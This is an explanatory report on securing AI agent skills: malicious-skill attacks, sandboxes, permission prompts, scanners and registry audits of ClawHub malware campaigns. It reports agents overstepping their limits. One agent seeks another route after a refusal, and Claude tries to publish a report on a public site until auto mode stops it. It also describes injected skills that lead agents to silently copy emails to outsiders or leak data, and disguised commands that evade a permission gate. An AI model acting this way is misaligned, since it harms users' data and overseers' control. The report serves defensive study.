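In many of the failures, the agent finished the user's task and treated the harmful step as part of the job. One user asked for a status email, and the skill's template listed an undisclosed recipient as a default. When the attack succeeded, the agent wrote the requested email correctly but silently copied in the other address. Another user asked for a transcript of a recording, and the skill's script produced it but also included a preview of the text in a message to an outside "telemetry" server. A user who checked only the finished work would see nothing wrong in either case.

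Agents were better at noticing hidden text and blatant injected instructions. They did worst when an attack changed system settings, altered configuration for future sessions or connected a new service, all of which look like ordinary setup work.

The researchers then gave Sonnet in Claude Code standing instructions from an imaginary developer who was in a hurry, did not want to be asked for confirmation, and had approved destructive commands in advance. Blocks fell from 56 to 52, which Zhuang and colleagues treat as evidence that a user's preferences change an agent's safety. But successful attacks also fell, from 33 to 31, and differences this small could be due to chance.

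AgentTrap measures the agents' judgement but not the products' own sandboxes, because the researchers replaced each product's way of running commands with their own for safety and consistency. The attacks are spread roughly evenly across 16 kinds of harm, so an 82% success rate does not predict how often a typical malicious skill would succeed. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which AgentTrap did not test.

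### A note-syncing skill under three policies

To see what a sandbox could add, suppose an attacker has taken control of a skill that, much like the Granola skill, copies meeting notes from an online service into a folder. The skill needs to read a login token, contact the service and save files.

Under the first policy, the agent has no restrictions. Under the second, it can read only the token and the notes folder, and write only to that folder. The third also limits it to contacting the notes service. The results follow from these rules, assuming the sandbox works perfectly and covers every tool the agent has.

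| What the skill tries to do | Unrestricted | Files limited | Files and network limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful actions** | | | |
| Steal login keys from another folder | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |
| Change a startup file so that it runs at every login | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |
| Send the notes or token to the attacker's server | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped |
| Download and run malware | Succeeds | Succeeds, but the malware reaches only the same files | Stopped |
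| Delete the saved notes | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Share the notes with the attacker through the notes service | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| **Useful actions** | | | |
| Copy new notes into the folder | Works | Works | Works |
| Schedule a sync every six hours | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Save a second copy in another folder | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Fetch images from other websites | Works | Works | Fails |

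Limiting file access protects the rest of the computer but not the notes, which may be what the attacker wants. The network rule removes most of that risk. OpenAI uses a similar policy for its staff's Codex sessions, allowing expected destinations and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones (OpenAI's *running codex safely*).

Masking could in principle stop the skill from copying the login token too. But on macOS, Claude Code makes a masked file unreadable instead of supplying a placeholder. The real Granola skill reads its token from a macOS folder, so masking the token would stop the skill from syncing.

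Users can restore each lost function by adding an exception, but an exception can easily grant more access than they intended. Docker, a tool for running programs in containers, does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither do most database clients. Anthropic's remedy is to run them outside it, with the user's full access. If a user makes an exception for the command "docker compose", the agent can edit the file that controls what the command does, then run the command without restrictions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

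### Harm within the access a user has granted

Two of the harms in the table succeed under every policy because they use the same access as the skill's legitimate work. The sandbox can detect that the agent changed a file in the notes folder, but not whether the user wanted the change. Similarly, the agent emails the undisclosed recipient through a mail service it needs. A read-only login token would prevent the skill from sharing notes through the service, but only if the service offers one.

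The problem doesn't require a malicious skill either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), a study of software practitioners' permission decisions, points out that an agent can respect every permission boundary and still exceed the task. When a user refuses a request, the agent may look for another way to get the same result. At Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode stopped it.

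Auto mode tries to judge whether the user authorised each action the agent proposes, which a sandbox cannot do. Its classifier reads the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, so these cannot directly influence its decisions.

In Anthropic's original tests, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some code does not clearly authorise overwriting its history.

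Anthropic does not report whether any of these actions came from a skill. Skills could make consent harder to judge, because the user chose to install the instructions but may never have read them.

### Approval fatigue and disabled protections

Permission prompts would settle the question of consent if users read them carefully. By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of them, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless.

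In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The comparison favours a product that Anthropic was about to make the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and might have paid less attention than people whose own files are at risk. But the 17% and 5% rates were both measured under the same artificial conditions, so low stakes alone do not explain the fall.

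Prompts are also hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that many agents show the raw command, which technical users may understand but most other people will not. Approving even a simple command such as "python3 setup.py" authorises everything in that script, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). That study examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not shown what the command would do. Some reports fell into both groups.

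Many people stop the prompts altogether. Anthropic's figures from mid-2026 show how common this was shortly before auto mode became the default:

- 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, which skips permission prompts.
- 62% of users had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

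These figures concern prompts, and Anthropic does not report how many users turn the sandbox on. But bypass mode also weakens the sandbox. Unless the user has set a strict allowlist, commands can contact addresses nobody has approved, and the agent can retry a failed command outside the sandbox without asking.

Users who turn off prompts may still watch what the agent does. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than beginners, but they also interrupt the agent more often (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Interrupting may stop a mistake that unfolds over several minutes, but a script can send a password in less than a second, too quickly for a user to interrupt.

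Rules written in advance reduce prompts, but a permission that made sense for one task may be wrong for the next. Michael and Roesner found this problem when they reviewed 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents, as cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). They also found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer whose reasoning they could not see.

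People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality rather than its safety. Reviewing plans is also a poor defence against the attacks that worked best in AgentTrap, because an agent that treats an extra email recipient as routine is unlikely to mention it in the plan.

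## Whether an independent scanner can replace the other controls

An independent scanner cannot replace registry moderation or a sandbox, because it can only report problems. It can't remove a skill from a registry or stop a message once the agent is running. Registry moderation and sandboxing can't replace a scanner either, because some skills reach users without passing through a registry, and some do damage through actions that a sandbox permits. In AgentTrap's email task, for example, a sandbox would have let the extra recipient through, but a scanner that read the skill's template before installation could have reported it.

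### What each control misses

| Kind of harm | Independent scanner | Registry moderation | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known malware | Recognises it if the file is in the skill's folder and the scanner uses malware signatures | Can block it for every user and ban the publisher | Doesn't recognise it, but limits what it can reach |
| Hidden instructions | Finds crude ones, but often misses those written like normal setup steps | Has the same difficulty with the text, but can also use the publisher's history | Ignores the text, but limits the commands that follow from it |
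| Excessive authority | Can list the access a skill wants, but not settle whether it is acceptable | Can label or refuse skills that don't disclose it, by one standard for all users | Can withhold access, usually from the whole agent |
| Change after approval | Finds it only if someone scans again, and only in the files | Can review each new version if it hosts the files | Applies the same limits to every version |
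| Misuse of granted access | Can show that it is possible, but not that it happens | Can usually act only after someone reports it | Allows it |

A scanner and a registry may detect the same malware, but OpenClaw points out that only the registry can block its download for everyone. Detection also depends on which scanner the user chooses. Koc and colleagues list malware reputation among SkillSpector's blind spots, so a user relying on SkillSpector alone would lose the VirusTotal check that flagged most of ClawHub's malicious skills.

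Malware can also arrive in a package that the skill installs. According to *Skills registry threat models* (2026), one skill can depend on packages from several package managers, such as npm for JavaScript and pip for Python, and the user never reads the list. These packages are outside the skill's folder, so neither a file scan nor the registry's stored copy fully covers them. A sandbox limits what they can do, but only if the installation runs inside it.

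Hidden instructions are hard for both scanners and registries to detect, because both depend on models that read the attacker's text. A control that acts on commands avoids that problem. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) describes a permission gate, a program that classifies each command an agent proposes and then allows, holds or blocks it. The gate never reads the skill's description, so reassuring wording there doesn't affect its decisions. Taneja and Weber's company, Pheo, sells the gate.

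An attacker can disguise the command instead. Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands using eight techniques, and the gate recognised an average of 52% across the techniques. It missed all three cases in which one step downloaded a script and a later step ran it. A sandbox that blocks the download address still stops the download, because the connection is the same however the attacker words the command.

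Taneja and Weber also describe three kinds of harm that their gate cannot detect. A skill might send messages to an address fixed in its instructions. It might automate an account while avoiding detection, using actions that each look unremarkable. Or it might have far more access to private data than its purpose requires, even though no single action is out of proportion. They say a scanner like SkillSpector is built to catch these problems, but they did not test this. Since they sell the gate, their admission that it can't replace a scanner is fairly persuasive.

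A user's own scan has an advantage over the audits on an index such as skills.sh when a skill changes after approval, because it can cover the exact files the user has just downloaded. A scan of the fake Paperclip skills after 11 July would at least have included the new setup guide.

An agent following a skill can run commands that differ from the documented ones, even when the skill's files stay the same. Taneja and Weber recorded 144 commands that Claude Sonnet 5 issued while following 39 skills. Only two appeared word for word in the documentation, and 50 belonged to a category absent from the documented commands. All 50 were ordinary shell commands, so the differences in this small test were not dangerous. Still, a scan could not have predicted exactly what the agent would run.

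None of the three controls handles misuse of granted access well. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) notes that a scanner checks a skill once, before the skill runs, so it never observes the skill sending data. Tools that monitor a running agent can miss misuse too. In the paper's tests, when an attack added messages, a tool called SkillGuard checked the type of action but not where the messages were going. If a skill's script sends the data itself, a monitor of the agent's actions records only the command that launched the script.

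### How much a second scanner adds

A scanner can catch some of the bad skills that a registry misses. How many it catches depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. As an invented example, suppose attackers submit 100 bad skills to a registry, which blocks 60 and misses 40. A user then runs a scanner that catches 60% of all bad skills. The table shows three ways these results could combine.

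| How the errors are related | Scanner would catch, of the 60 blocked | Scanner catches, of the 40 missed | Bad skills remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 24 | 16 |
| Partly shared | 52 | 8 | 32 |
| The registry already ran this scanner and blocked only what it flagged | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The scanner's sensitivity is 60% in every row, so a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure whether the scanner caught most of the registry's misses or none of them. Users need to know what share of those misses the scanner catches, but neither Koc and colleagues nor Xiong and Zhang report this for ClawHub.

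Xiong and Zhang's results suggest that assuming independent errors could be far too optimistic. Static analysis and VirusTotal together caught only about a tenth of the skills that worried human reviewers but got past the LLM-based scanner. At that rate, about 36 of the 40 bad skills in the example would remain.

Scanners share errors partly because they read the same files, so they all miss instructions that an attacker adds to an outside website after the scan. Two scanners may also use the same language model. Attackers can create shared errors on purpose by revising a skill until it passes several public scanners.

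A sandbox is less likely to repeat a scanner's mistakes, because it doesn't depend on judging the skill. If it contained half of the 16 bad skills left in the first row, 8 could still do damage. That half is an average, so the sandbox might stop every skill that contacts an unfamiliar server and none that misuses the user's own email account. The attack with the undisclosed recipient could get past all three controls, since the template looks ordinary, the folder contains no malware and the agent has permission to send email.

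### SkillSpector as a second opinion on ClawHub

SkillSpector is a public tool that is also part of ClawHub's review. OpenClaw says SkillSpector's findings appear on ClawHub as advisories and do not automatically block a skill. In one case, SkillSpector produced 173 findings, and ClawHub's reviewing model still labelled the skill suspicious rather than malicious.

ClawHub therefore doesn't quite match the last row of the table. It considers SkillSpector's flags but overrules many of them, and in May about a third of the skills it rated clean had at least one flag. A user who reruns SkillSpector and rejects all of those skills might avoid some bad ones that ClawHub let through, but might also reject many good ones. This mostly applies a stricter rule to evidence ClawHub already had, and the user could get much the same result by reading the advisories on each skill's page.

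If SkillSpector finds nothing in a skill that ClawHub has rated clean, the user has learned very little. The user learns more if the scan uses a newer version of SkillSpector or a different language model, or if the files have changed since the review.

A scanner the registry has not already used is likely to provide a better second opinion. For ClawHub, that could be Cisco's or Snyk's. For skills.sh, where Gen, Socket and Snyk supply the audits, it could be Cisco's or SkillSpector. These scanners may make some of the same errors as the ones the registry uses, but their results are still new evidence.

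### Skills that no registry reviews

Many skills are on GitHub but not in any major registry. Holzbauer and colleagues found 91,583 that were in none of the three marketplaces they crawled, which was 38% of the distinct skills they collected. They also extracted 77,456 skill folders from repositories that skills.sh linked to, beyond the listed skills they had downloaded. A developer who copies one of these skills gets no registry verdict on it.

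Private skills, which a company writes for its own staff, don't pass through a public registry. NVIDIA's SkillSpector can scan a local folder or zip file and save the results in SARIF, a standard format that many code-review tools can read. A team could therefore check every change to a private skill before colleagues receive it. Careless mistakes are probably a greater concern than malice, because the company's own employees write these skills.

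Other skills come from indexes with little or no moderation. *Skills registry threat models* notes that many skills registries are just curated lists of GitHub repositories, whose owners can still change the skills.

In all these cases, an independent scanner may be the only automatic check before use. But it replaces only the registry's inspection of the files. A user who scans a copied skill still has no moderation history for its publisher, no reports from other users and no warning if someone later discovers an attack.

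*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an alternative for people who may be unable to use their operating system's sandboxing. They add custom instructions and a scanning skill so that the agent has new skills checked by SandyClaw, a service from the security company Permiso. This is partly to keep the agent from reading a malicious skill at all. The agent's settings also restrict its tools in case an attack gets past the scan, for example by preventing it from deleting files with a shell command.

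This arrangement is weaker than a sandbox. The scan depends on the agent following its instructions, and blocking one command doesn't stop a permitted script from deleting the files another way.

A local scanner can also check how a user's installed skills work together, which a registry doesn't do if it reviews skills one at a time. *Scan Before You Install* gives the example of a backup skill that copies login keys into a shared folder and a debugging skill that uploads recent files from that folder to a public site. Both skills have a legitimate purpose, but a malicious web page could cause the agent to run the backup skill and then the debugging skill, which would publish the keys without any change to either skill.

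The researchers found two real combinations of this kind among 1,587 skills from GitHub and built working attacks for both. One combined a skill that retrieves past conversations with one that posts Slack messages. Finding such combinations requires a scanner designed for the purpose. The researchers say Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector analyse skills one at a time, although Cisco's has an option that looks for overlapping descriptions.

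Their scanner also suggests repairs, which for 47 of 55 findings stopped the researchers' attack without breaking the skill's normal task. Such repairs could be especially useful for copied skills, since most copies never receive the original author's fixes.

### Organisations with stricter rules than the registry

A registry applies one standard to everyone, but organisations differ in what they allow, so a skill can pass the registry's checks and still break an organisation's rules. Taneja and Weber looked for such skills in ClawHub's public data. Of 66,192 skills, 29,257 had clean results from all three scanners and from ClawHub's final review. Among those, they found 705 that told agents to do something many organisations forbid, including 658 that told them to download code from the internet and run it.

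A two-person startup might accept a single command that downloads and runs an installer from the software publisher oomol, but a bank might not. A widely used set of security rules from the Center for Internet Security calls for technical controls that let only authorised scripts run. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that it is not yet settled how auditors would apply such rules to AI agents.

The figure of 705 makes the practice look more common than it is, because oomol published 506 of the skills. The rest came from 134 other publishers, most of whom had only one. Taneja and Weber checked 100 of the 705 by hand, judged 92 to be correct detections, and found no sign of malicious intent in those 92. But they were assessing their own tool, and only one person checked the skills.

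An organisation could use an independent scanner to find these skills before anyone installs them. Cisco's scanner, for instance, accepts custom rules, and Taneja and Weber's search was a kind of scan of the commands written in each SKILL.md. Scanning is a useful addition even if ClawHub's verdicts are all correct, because a skill that isn't malicious can still do something the organisation doesn't permit.

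Rejecting skills at installation can be stricter than necessary. When Claude Sonnet 5 tried to install and test 53 skills of this kind, it attempted a forbidden action with only 23, and the gate stopped it every time. An organisation that rejected all 53 in advance would have lost 30 skills that caused no such problem in the test.

Stopping actions as they happen takes up people's time instead, because a cautious organisation might want someone to review each command the gate held or blocked, about 3.2 per skill. Letting ordinary shell commands run unattended would have reduced the number to about 0.5. An organisation could use a scanner to reject skills that clearly break its rules, and a gate or sandbox to stop forbidden actions that the scan did not predict. Taneja and Weber also suggest making the gate stricter for any skill that a registry has not rated clean, but they have not tested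 this.

### Where the experts disagree

Security researchers broadly agree that people shouldn't rely on a scanner's result alone to judge whether a skill is safe, but they disagree about what to use instead.

Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* puts the least trust in scanners. It strongly discourages using public marketplaces for agents that do sensitive work. It recommends that organisations choose skills from sources they know, stay on a fixed version and control who can add or update a skill. Trail of Bits, which maintains a curated collection itself, argues that better scanners would help only slightly. Skills mix code, data and ordinary language, so an attacker has many places to hide an instruction. The cost of running language models gives scanner developers a reason to use weaker models and check only part of a skill. An instruction that is harmless in one company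 may also be malicious in another.

Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, prefer layered governance, in which each control covers a different risk. They would add sandboxed tests and runtime monitoring of agents to the scanners that ClawHub already uses. They argue that a registry relying on one scanner would miss whatever that scanner misses. However, their employers supply several of these layers, and they did not test how many harmful skills the whole system stops.

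Holzbauer and colleagues want scanners to check each flag against the surrounding repository, which often explains why a skill looks alarming. An independent scanner can do this as well as a registry can for a public GitHub skill, but not for a skill that arrives as a single file. They also call for stronger publisher authentication and fixed copies of skills, which only the platforms can provide.

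Xiong and Zhang argue most directly against replacing one control with another, writing that "No observed layer substitutes for another". A complete registry record doesn't show that anyone reviewed the skill, a rule match doesn't show what the skill does when it runs, and scanners that agree can still be wrong. On ClawHub, 99.5% of listings had an automated review status in June, but 77.9% had neither a star nor a comment from a user. Xiong and Zhang therefore want registries to show whether a label comes from a metadata check, an automated scan or a human inspection. They argue for keeping runtime controls because file inspection has limits, but they did not test sandboxes and so did not measure their benefit.

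The sharpest disagreement is about public registries. Koc and colleagues want to improve them, while Trail of Bits wants sensitive organisations to avoid them. For a bank whose staff need 50 skills, Trail of Bits has the stronger case, because the bank can check each source and control every update. Someone choosing among tens of thousands of skills for personal use can't do that, so layered checks are more practical. The bank would still have reason to scan its skills, since even a trusted author can be careless.

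## How outside researchers have acted as auditors of registries

A scan before installation protects the user who runs it, but researchers can also scan a whole registry. They download every skill they can get and report any malicious ones they find to the registry's operator. If the operator removes those skills, the audit also protects people who have never run a scanner.

An auditor can also spot patterns that don't show up in a single skill's folder. A fake updater may look like an ordinary skill with an awkward setup step. In February 2026, one ClawHub account offered 28 copies of such a tool, each with random characters after its name, which is much harder to explain as innocent.

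### The reports of February 2026

OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) dates the first malicious skills to 27 January and the main wave to the three days from 31 January. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* identifies the researcher as Paul McCarty, who published his findings on 1 February and had counted 386 malicious skills by 3 February. That total includes at least one skill he described in his notes as not yet malicious. McCarty wrote repeatedly to ClawHub's administrators and to Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, before Steinberger answered one of his Twitter posts.

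In the same period, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. An OpenClaw agent did much of the work, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. They identified 341 malicious skills, or 12% of the registry, and attributed 335 of them to a campaign they named ClawHavoc. Koi sent ClawHub the full list and published it. By 16 February, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones, or about 8%. Koi does not report how many findings Yomtov rejected or estimate how many malicious skills the audit missed.

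In *From Automation to Infection*, published on 2 February 2026, VirusTotal reports analysing more than 3,016 skills. It judged all 314 of those from a single account, hightower6eu, to be malicious. No antivirus engine flagged one fake Yahoo Finance skill, but a language model detected that its instructions required users to download and run an outside program.

These counts can't be added together, because the researchers largely found the same skills. McCarty attributed 354 of his 386 to hightower6eu, and 26 of the 28 fake updaters on his list also appear on Koi's. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* gives a higher total, at least 1,184 malicious skills in ClawHub's history, but 677 of those also came from hightower6eu. The overlap makes the individual findings more credible, although the researchers may have read one another's reports.

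### How far the reports changed ClawHub

OpenClaw's first response was to let users report skills. According to an article archived by the AI Incident Database, ClawHub would automatically hide any skill that more than three users had reported. OpenClaw then announced that VirusTotal would scan every published skill. OneClickClaw, a hosting service, dates the announcement to 7 February.

VirusTotal's influence on this decision is the easiest to trace. On 2 February it advised registries to scan skills at publication and offered to work with OpenClaw. Five days later, VirusTotal's Bernardo Quintero was one of three people who signed OpenClaw's announcement.

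Koi's influence is harder to establish. In the announcement, OpenClaw refers only to "documented cases" of attackers trying to exploit AI agent platforms and does not credit Koi or McCarty. The Decoder presents the partnership as a response to the attack. Unit 42's *OpenClaw’s Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat* says that the February findings, including Koi's, prompted the partnership. But Unit 42 has a reason to credit Koi, because it is part of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that lists Koi's product among its own. The reports very probably led OpenClaw to introduce scanning sooner, but none of these accounts shows what it had already planned or how much each report mattered.

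The link between reports and removals is clearer. By McCarty's last update, ClawHub had deleted the hightower6eu account and at least two others. Antiy counted 3,498 skills left on ClawHub after a large-scale removal and found that some were malicious. Snyk found a skill posing as ClawHub's own command-line tool on 2 February, when it had 7,743 downloads. ClawHub removed it the next day, and the attacker published a renamed version later that day.

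Deleting a skill from ClawHub did not delete it from OpenClaw's public GitHub repository, which served as a backup of the registry. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* warned that many people were copying the whole repository for their own use, and so were receiving skills that ClawHub had already removed. OpenSourceMalware raised this with OpenClaw several times without getting the skills taken down.

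### What auditors found once scanning was in force

Within days of the announcement, OpenSourceMalware found 40 more malicious skills from two accounts. The skills' files contained no malware, but they directed users to a fake OpenClaw website that contained it. ClawHub's new scan therefore had little to detect. Vercel, which hosted the website, had taken it offline by 9 February after working with OpenSourceMalware. This cut off the download for all 40 skills, including any copies on GitHub.

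Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May 2026, while VirusTotal and ClawHub's own review were screening skills. Its researchers inspected skills' files, traced the programs and websites the skills led to, and compared their findings with the screening results on ClawHub's pages. They identified five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Unit 42 does not report how many skills it examined or how it chose them, so the study does not show how often harmful skills got through.

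Two of the five were assistants for users of TradingView, a financial-charts service, and installed password-stealing software on Macs. An attacker published them on 17 May with the same kind of fake prerequisite as the ClawHavoc skills. ClawHub passed one and had no verdict on the other. This is the most damaging result for the registry, because more than 300 skills had used the same trick in February and researchers had described it publicly.

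In the third skill, the attacker had padded a file to 22 MB, which is larger than many scanners will read. The security company JFrog had disclosed the skill in March, but users could still download it from ClawHub in mid-May, at least six weeks later. ClawHub did not need a scanner to find this skill, because JFrog had already detected it. Either the finding did not reach anyone who could remove the skill, or it did not persuade them.

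The other two skills contained no conventional malware. One offered financial advice but always sent users to links that earned its publisher a commission, and the publisher could change the recommended products after installation. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency for a token launch in which its operator bought first at the lowest price. Unit 42 classifies both as threats. A registry might reasonably remove them for deception, but neither contains anything an antivirus engine is designed to detect.

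After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them all and banned the accounts involved. Unit 42 does not state how long that took. The table lists these cases alongside the February reports.

| Finder | What it found | How long the skills had been available | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSourceMalware, 1–3 February | 386 skills | About a week at most | ClawHub deleted several accounts, but copies stayed on GitHub |
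| Koi, early February | 341 skills, later 824 | Probably a week or less for most of the 341 | ClawHub removed skills from the early campaigns or marked them malicious |
| VirusTotal, 2 February | 314 skills from one account | A few days for most | ClawHub deleted the account |
| Snyk, 2 February | A fake ClawHub tool | Not reported | ClawHub removed it on 3 February, and a renamed version appeared |
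| OpenSourceMalware, about 9 February | 40 skills leading to a fake website | Not reported | Vercel took the website offline |
| Unit 42, February–May | Two password stealers | From 17 May | OpenClaw deleted both |
| JFrog in March, then Unit 42 | One skill with a padded file | At least six weeks after JFrog's disclosure | OpenClaw deleted it after Unit 42's report |
| Unit 42, February–May | Two financial schemes | Not reported | OpenClaw deleted both |

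Researchers noticed the attack in the first three rows almost at once because it was so large. The small cases lasted longer. One careful skill is much harder for an auditor to notice than 300 copies, so the short detection times in February are a poor guide to how quickly audits find other attacks.

Other auditors test a registry's review process instead of searching its catalogue. In June, Trail of Bits got malicious test skills past ClawHub's detector and all three scanners on skills.sh. It spent less than an hour on three of the four skills.

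### The auditors' commercial interests

Most of these outside researchers sell security products. Koi used its report to introduce Clawdex, a skill that checks other skills against Koi's list of malicious ones, and to promote its commercial platform. Snyk recommended its own tools, and Unit 42 listed the Palo Alto Networks products that protect against the threats it described. VirusTotal demonstrated its new language-model analysis and then became ClawHub's supplier, so it can no longer assess the registry's verdicts as an outsider.

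A company in this position has an incentive to count generously and to describe its findings as new. It also has little to gain from publishing an audit that found nothing, so the published audits probably overstate how much malware a typical audit would find. The early estimates also reflect an exceptional few weeks. Bitdefender, another security company, classed about 17% of the skills it analysed as malicious, compared with Koi's 12%.

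The individual findings are easier to trust than the percentages. Koi, OpenSourceMalware and Unit 42 published the names of skills and the fingerprints of malicious files, so other researchers could check their findings. OpenClaw deleted all five skills that Unit 42 reported, even though it had a reputation to protect.

Clawdex can check skills that are already installed, which ClawHub cannot do by removing a listing. Koi's list can therefore still help a user after ClawHub has deleted the skill's listing. This protection depends on Koi keeping the list current, and it covers only attacks that someone has already found.

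University researchers have less commercial interest in auditing ClawHub, but fewer of them have done so. Xiong and Zhang, of Monash University, tested the scanners' accuracy rather than trying to get particular skills removed. *ClawdPwned*, a study listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, dealt with malicious instructions in OpenClaw's skills repository.

### The data an audit needs

An auditor first needs a way to list and download the whole registry, which ClawHub provides through an API. As of November 2026, OpenClaw's *API v1* sets a limit of 1,200 downloads a minute from one IP address. At that rate, an auditor could download all 68,096 skills listed in July in about an hour. The API also provides scan results and moderation information for individual skills, so an auditor can compare a scanner's findings with ClawHub's own.

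For some skills hosted on GitHub, the API returns directions to the repository instead of the files, so the auditor depends on the repository still existing.

Second, auditors need version history. Without it, they can't tell whether a skill was malicious from the start or became so in an update, or how long users were exposed. ClawHub's API lists each skill's versions, but OpenClaw tells outside catalogues not to bypass the API's filters to copy hidden or blocked content. That rule helps stop malware from spreading through copies, but it also means that an outsider who didn't save a skill before its removal may be unable to check whether ClawHub was right to remove it.

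The third requirement is a stable identifier. ClawHub lets owners rename, merge and transfer skills, so an auditor who tracks them by name could count a renamed skill as one removal and one addition. Xiong and Zhang used the registry's internal identifiers instead, and found that 63,574 of the 65,175 skills listed in June (97.5%) were still there in July. They could not determine from the identifiers whether moderators had removed the other 1,601 skills or their authors had withdrawn them.

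### Data that disappeared, and data that ClawHub released

Xiong and Zhang lost access to two sources during their study. The first was the public GitHub repository of ClawHub's skill files. They copied it on 20 March, but it was inaccessible when they tried to update their copy in June, and still was on 19 July.

This appears to be the repository that OpenSourceMalware had criticised for keeping malicious skills. OpenClaw may have closed it for that reason, but Xiong and Zhang do not give a reason. Closing it removed a source of malware for people who had been copying the whole repository, but also the easiest public record of what ClawHub used to contain. Researchers now need a saved copy to study that record.

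The loss limited Xiong and Zhang's test of scanner accuracy, which covered only skills that matched their March copy. That copy could not include anything published or updated after 20 March. Partly for that reason, their accuracy figures cover less than half a percent of the listings they started with. The researchers also lost data through their own methods, because their June crawl overwrote most of the March records.

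The second source was the text of users' comments. ClawHub's pages showed comments in March, but the site and its API later stopped providing them. By June, Xiong and Zhang could see how many comments a skill had but couldn't read them. Only 1.72% of skills had any comments, so little text was lost, but a comment warning that a skill had stolen someone's password would still have been valuable to an auditor.

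Despite these losses, outside researchers still have the May dataset that Koc and colleagues released. It includes verdicts, scanner results, the text of each SKILL.md and, for 13,255 skills, other files from the skill's folder. Before publishing it, Koc and colleagues searched the files for passwords and keys and blanked out 387 strings that looked like secrets. Few registries give outsiders this much material for questioning their decisions. Taneja and Weber's search for skills that break companies' rules shows what an outside group can do with public ClawHub data.

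The dataset is less useful for checking how well ClawHub responds to attacks. It contains only the latest public version of each skill on one day, 31 May, although the source data held 187,423 records. Skills that ClawHub had removed by then are missing, so the data cannot show how long they were available. The dataset also lacks human labels, which Koc and colleagues plan to add in a later version. And because OpenClaw decides what to release and when, the dataset doesn't replace an auditor's own regular copies of the registry.

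### How researchers report what they find

OpenClaw promised a formal process for security reports, with defined response times, when it announced the VirusTotal partnership. In the meantime, it offered an email address for reports. ClawHub's current guidance separates two kinds of report but sets no deadline for either.

Signed-in users can report a malicious skill with a button on its page. This suits someone who has found one bad skill, but not an auditor with a long list. In February each user could have only 20 active reports, so Koi would have needed 18 accounts to report the 341 skills it had found. Skills were hidden automatically only after more than three users reported them, so a lone researcher could not get a skill hidden this way. These limits make it harder for a rival to get an honest publisher's skill hidden through false reports, and OpenClaw also warns that it may act against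 accounts that abuse reporting.

ClawHub handles flaws in the registry itself, including its scanning and moderation, through GitHub's security advisory system. According to ClawHub's *Security*, it keeps these flaws private by default unless they affect users. This gives ClawHub time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. But if the fix is slow, users keep trusting a scan that a researcher has already shown how to evade.

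Neither set of guidance describes a way to submit hundreds of skills at once, nor addresses researchers who upload harmless test skills to see whether the review catches them. Researchers have instead contacted people directly. Koi sent its list to ClawHub's security team, while McCarty tried email and two social networks before he got an answer.

Response times on skills.sh have also varied, from no more than 12 hours for the fake Paperclip skills to at least three days for a skill in the TrojanPony campaign. A public log of report and removal dates would let outsiders see whether such delays are typical.

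## Who sets a scanner's rules, who can appeal and who is liable

A scanner's flag can protect thousands of users, but it can also drive away most of an honest publisher's audience. Whether the flag is a mistake often depends on what whoever wrote the rule considers acceptable.

### Policy choices behind a flag

ClawHub rated the browser-automation skill pkiv/browse malicious for promoting ways around bot detection. ClawKit's *browse*, a page in an unofficial skills directory, describes the skill as a guide to automating a web browser with the tool Stagehand and the hosting service Browserbase. People use such automation to fill in forms or collect prices from websites. Koc and colleagues list residential proxies, which make automated visits appear to come from people's homes, among the evasion methods the skill promotes. They argue that a registry can reasonably refuse to distribute a tool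 designed for abuse even when malware scanners find nothing.

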